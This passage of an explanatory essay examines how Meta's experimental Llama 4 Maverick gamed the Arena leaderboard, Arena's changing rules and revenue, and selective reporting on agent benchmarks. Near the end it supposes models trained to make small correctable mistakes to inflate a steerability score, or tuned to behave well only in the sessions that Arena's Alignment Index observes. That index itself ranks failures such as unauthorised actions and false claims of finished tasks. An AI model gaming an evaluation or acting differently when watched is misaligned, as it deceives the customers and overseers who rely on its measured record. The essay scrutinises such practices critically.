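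The minimum number of votes for a listing has fallen from 2,000 to 1,000, although Arena says it typically collects more. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants, luck would add about 22 points on average to its best score at the new minimum, compared with 16 at the old one. The tag warns readers about this but doesn't correct the score.

Arena's current rules omit two promises from LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which they replaced. In the old policy, the company promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena now promises only "a fraction" of its data. The old policy also limited the sample of votes that a developer could receive from a private test to 20%, and the new one states no limit. Arena may still keep both promises in practice, but if it has dropped the limit, a developer can learn more from private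 testing than Meta could when it tested its 27 variants.

### The experimental Maverick under the 2026 rules

Suppose Meta had submitted the experimental Maverick under the policy of April 2026.

1. **Private testing:** Arena lets Meta test its variants privately, as it did in 2025, and keep the other variants' scores secret.
2. **Public listing:** The experimental Maverick has no public weights or API, and Meta never claimed that its assistant ran it, so Arena should refuse to list it.
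3. **Early release:** Arena has since added a way to list a model shortly before it becomes public. Meta would have to let visitors chat with the model on Arena's site, publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that it was identical to the planned release. Meta could not truthfully have confirmed this while planning to release a different Maverick.
4. **Removal:** If Meta had signed anyway, Arena would remove the entry once it established that the two models differed.

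The second step should therefore have stopped the experimental Maverick. But the site already had a rule in 2025 that restricted the leaderboard to public models, and it listed this one anyway. The written confirmation is a bigger improvement, because it would have made someone at Meta consider whether the models matched and would have left a record of what Meta told the site. Neither company has published what Meta told the site about Llama 4.

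Arena requires that written confirmation only for early releases. A developer that publishes a model's weights on launch day can have it listed as an open-weight model without confirming that it is the same model Arena tested, even if most of its votes come from an earlier anonymous test. Arena would mark the score as preliminary, and new votes would correct it if they were collected on the public version. If the staff again confused two versions of a model, as they did with Maverick, they could keep collecting votes for the wrong one.

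The April policy also lets the developer of a public model choose its system prompt without publishing the prompt. Meta could prompt the released Maverick to give long, warm, heavily formatted answers, which are much of what distinguished the experimental version. That would probably recover some of the difference in score without changing the model's weights, though nobody has measured how much.

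Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the same policy, leaves out the sentence about system prompts. It is probably newer, because it covers the site's agent mode, which came after April. It also restricts the leaderboard to first-party models that are available worldwide, and lists Meta AI as an example of a qualifying service. Under this version, running the experimental Maverick in Meta's assistant in a few countries would not have qualified it for the leaderboard.

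Even if Arena enforced its policy perfectly, removing an entry would not withdraw the developer's advertisements. Arena also sends developers their private scores and sets no rule about quoting them. Removing the experimental Maverick as soon as people spotted the discrepancy would still have come after most of the launch coverage.

Meta could also have stayed within the rules by publishing the experimental Maverick as a second download. Developers could then have used the model that earned the score, which would have answered Willison's complaint. Lambert's worry that tuning for the leaderboard weakens other skills would have remained, and Arena's policy isn't meant to prevent such tuning.

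Adjusting scores for length and formatting may do more to discourage tuning models for the leaderboard. By August 2025 this adjustment, called style control, seems to have been LMArena's default for ordinary chat, since its changelog announced the unadjusted method as an exception for the search leaderboard. Developers therefore gain less from length and formatting than Meta did. The experimental Maverick still came fifth under style control, so the adjustment reduces the reward but doesn't remove it.

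### Arena's income from the developers it ranks

LMArena became a company in April 2025, the month Llama 4 came out, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). On 16 September, it announced its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, which sells feedback from the site's visitors to model developers and other businesses. The service's annualised revenue reached about $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026.

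Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the figure at $3.1 billion by October.

Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. They pay based on how much they use the service. Sacra, an investment research firm, notes that this ties Arena's growth to how actively AI labs test and release models.

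So the company that decides whether to limit private testing earns more when developers test more. This doesn't show that money determined the policy. LMArena defended unlimited testing in spring 2025, months before it had a paid product, and its researchers had argued for the practice when the site was still an academic project. It does make the policy harder to change. A limit of three variants would have cost an academic project nothing in revenue, whereas a business that charges by volume might lose sales. (Arena's policy doesn't mention fees, so it's unclear how much private testing developers now pay for.)

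Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, answers the charge of a conflict of interest by describing the public leaderboard as a charity, according to the show notes for Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a podcast interview. Developers can't pay to add or remove a model, and the scores come from millions of real votes. When LMArena announced its first funding, it promised that the site would always be neutral.

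This is a good answer to the suspicion that companies buy their ranks, and no evidence has emerged that any company has done so. It is less convincing about the subtler advantage of knowing what voters like. A developer that buys detailed feedback from the same crowd that ranks its models can train the next version to please that crowd, and its higher score would then come from real votes.

The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) compares Arena's role to that of auditors and credit rating agencies. The comparison is apt but not entirely flattering, because companies pay their own auditors and bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them. Those industries rely on reputation and outside rules to keep auditors and agencies honest. Arena also has a reputation to protect, since companies would have little reason to pay for feedback from a leaderboard that people didn't trust.

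Arena has little competition. Yupp, the only other start-up built on crowdsourced comparisons, closed in March 2026. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a rival ranking called SEAL Showdown, but Meta owns almost half of Scale AI. The lack of competition may at least make it easier for Arena to refuse a demanding customer, because an unhappy developer has few alternatives.

### What Llama 4 cost Meta

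The main account of Mark Zuckerberg's reaction comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. The Decoder quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Many people then left.

Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI for about $14–15 billion and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, a short Particle.news digest, reports these details and presents the overhaul as a result of the benchmark controversy.

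That is probably too simple. LeCun's "this" could refer to the benchmarks or to Llama 4 as a whole. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, a VnExpress article on the same interview, gives both causes. In its account, disappointing progress on Llama had frustrated Zuckerberg, and he lost confidence in the team after the accusations of gaming.

Other evidence points mainly to the models. The reported delays over weak results came before anyone outside had seen a score, and executives reportedly blamed the Llama 4 team for Behemoth's slow progress, which had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. On Patel's podcast in late April, Zuckerberg sounded relaxed about tuning models for the leaderboard. He may have been angrier in private, but chief executives don't usually talk that way about a practice when they are about to dismantle a department over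 it.

Meta's purchases also suggest that it was trying to build better models, since a data-labelling company and a new research leader might help with that. To prevent another misleading chart, Meta only needed someone to check the announcement before it went out.

Meta would probably have reorganised even if it had advertised the released Maverick's true rank, because it would still have had a mediocre model, a troubled successor and several rivals pulling ahead. An apology might have been enough if Maverick had been excellent and only the score misleading. The benchmark affair may have affected the timing of the reorganisation, and it may explain why Zuckerberg brought in an outsider instead of giving the existing managers another chance. This is a judgement about motives, and it rests largely on LeCun's account.

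Other developers could therefore conclude that the consequences of such a dispute are fairly mild. The leaderboard's operator imposed no fines or bans, and the public criticism did not keep Meta away for long. Arena added Meta's Muse Spark to its text leaderboard on 9 April 2026 and has since listed Meta's image and video models.

Meta was also unusually easy to catch. Because it had published Maverick's weights, anyone could compare the released model's answers with those on the leaderboard. A company with a closed model can change it at any time, and outsiders have no copy of the old version to compare. The fear of embarrassment therefore deters open-weight developers more than it deters their closed rivals.

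### Meta's Muse models and other developers' settings

People are quick to suspect Meta's later scores because of its history. On 18 June 2026, Arena removed Muse Spark from Code Arena, its leaderboard for web programming, 57 days after adding it, and gave no reason.

Arena gave no reason for the removal, so it is not evidence of manipulation. The listed model could have differed from the public one, but there are more ordinary explanations. Arena also retires models that have become unavailable or that better and cheaper ones have overtaken, and Muse Spark 1.1 joined Code Arena about three weeks later. The removal does show a weakness in the one recommendation Arena fully adopted, which asked for a list of retired models but not for explanations.

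A serious case against a Muse score would need the kind of evidence that emerged about Llama 4, such as a listed version that didn't match the release, or two supposedly identical models that gave consistently different answers to the same prompts. Disappointment with a highly ranked model is not enough, since people may want different things from it than voters do.

Other companies have had similar naming problems. Arena's changelog shows that xAI's Grok 4 Fast joined the text leaderboard on 19 September 2025. On 5 December, a day after adding a separate reasoning version, LMArena renamed the entry "grok-4-fast-chat" to identify the variant. For eleven weeks, readers could have credited the score to the wrong Grok. There is no evidence in the record that xAI intended the ambiguity, or that the chat version was unavailable to the public.

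In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, three weeks after the model was first listed. Arena didn't explain why. Possibly the service behind the name had changed, so the older votes were for a somewhat different product.

Reasoning settings cause a related difficulty. Many newer models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning usually costs more and takes longer. Arena now tends to include this setting in the model's listed name. In autumn 2026, it listed Claude Opus 5.5 at "max" for web programming, "high" for ordinary text and "medium" for search. Arena doesn't say who chose these settings, and there may be good reasons for each.

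The result resembles LeCun's account of Meta using different versions for different benchmarks, except that here the weights may be the same and the labels are visible. A developer could still advertise all three ranks under the single name "Claude Opus 5.5". A customer would have to keep changing the setting to get that performance on every task, and would pay more for some tasks than for others.

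### Whether selective reporting has moved to agent benchmarks

Developers increasingly compete on how well their models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, the surrounding software that supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and decides when to try again. Arena lists some models both with and without OpenAI's Codex harness, which suggests that the harness affects the results.

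This gives a developer more ways to select a favourable result. Three reasoning settings, three harnesses and three system prompts make 27 combinations, the same as the number of private variants that Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta, and the developer can try them all without training a new model. It can run a public benchmark on its own computers, so no leaderboard operator would know how many combinations it tried. If it publishes the best score with a full description of the setup, customers can at least reproduce it. Otherwise, they face much the same problem as developers who downloaded Maverick.

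Developers can therefore report results selectively on agent benchmarks too, but it has not been proven that they are doing so to mislead people. Different models work better with different harnesses for legitimate technical reasons, so a gap between a company's own score and an independent one may only mean that the testers used a different harness.

Arena's agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, avoids part of the problem by observing real users' sessions. It records signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to repeat a request. But someone has to define each signal, and a poorly defined one can reward the wrong behaviour.

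The original "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes in a hundred turns and fixed nine would score 90%, while a model that made only one mistake and failed to fix it would score zero, despite getting more right. On 30 September, Arena began counting every turn it could judge. Two weeks later it corrected a similar flaw in its score for command-line work, which had ignored sessions without errors, and many models' positions shifted.

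Arena found and published these flaws itself, and it has not accused any developer of exploiting them. But a company could have raised a model's steerability score by training it to make small, easily corrected mistakes, much as Meta gained votes with its chatty Maverick.

On 8 October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index that ranks models on failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Developers can now use an Arena ranking to advertise a model's safety as well as its popularity. If a company tuned one version to behave well in the sessions used for the ranking and sold another, customers could trust an agent with access to their files based on a different agent's record.
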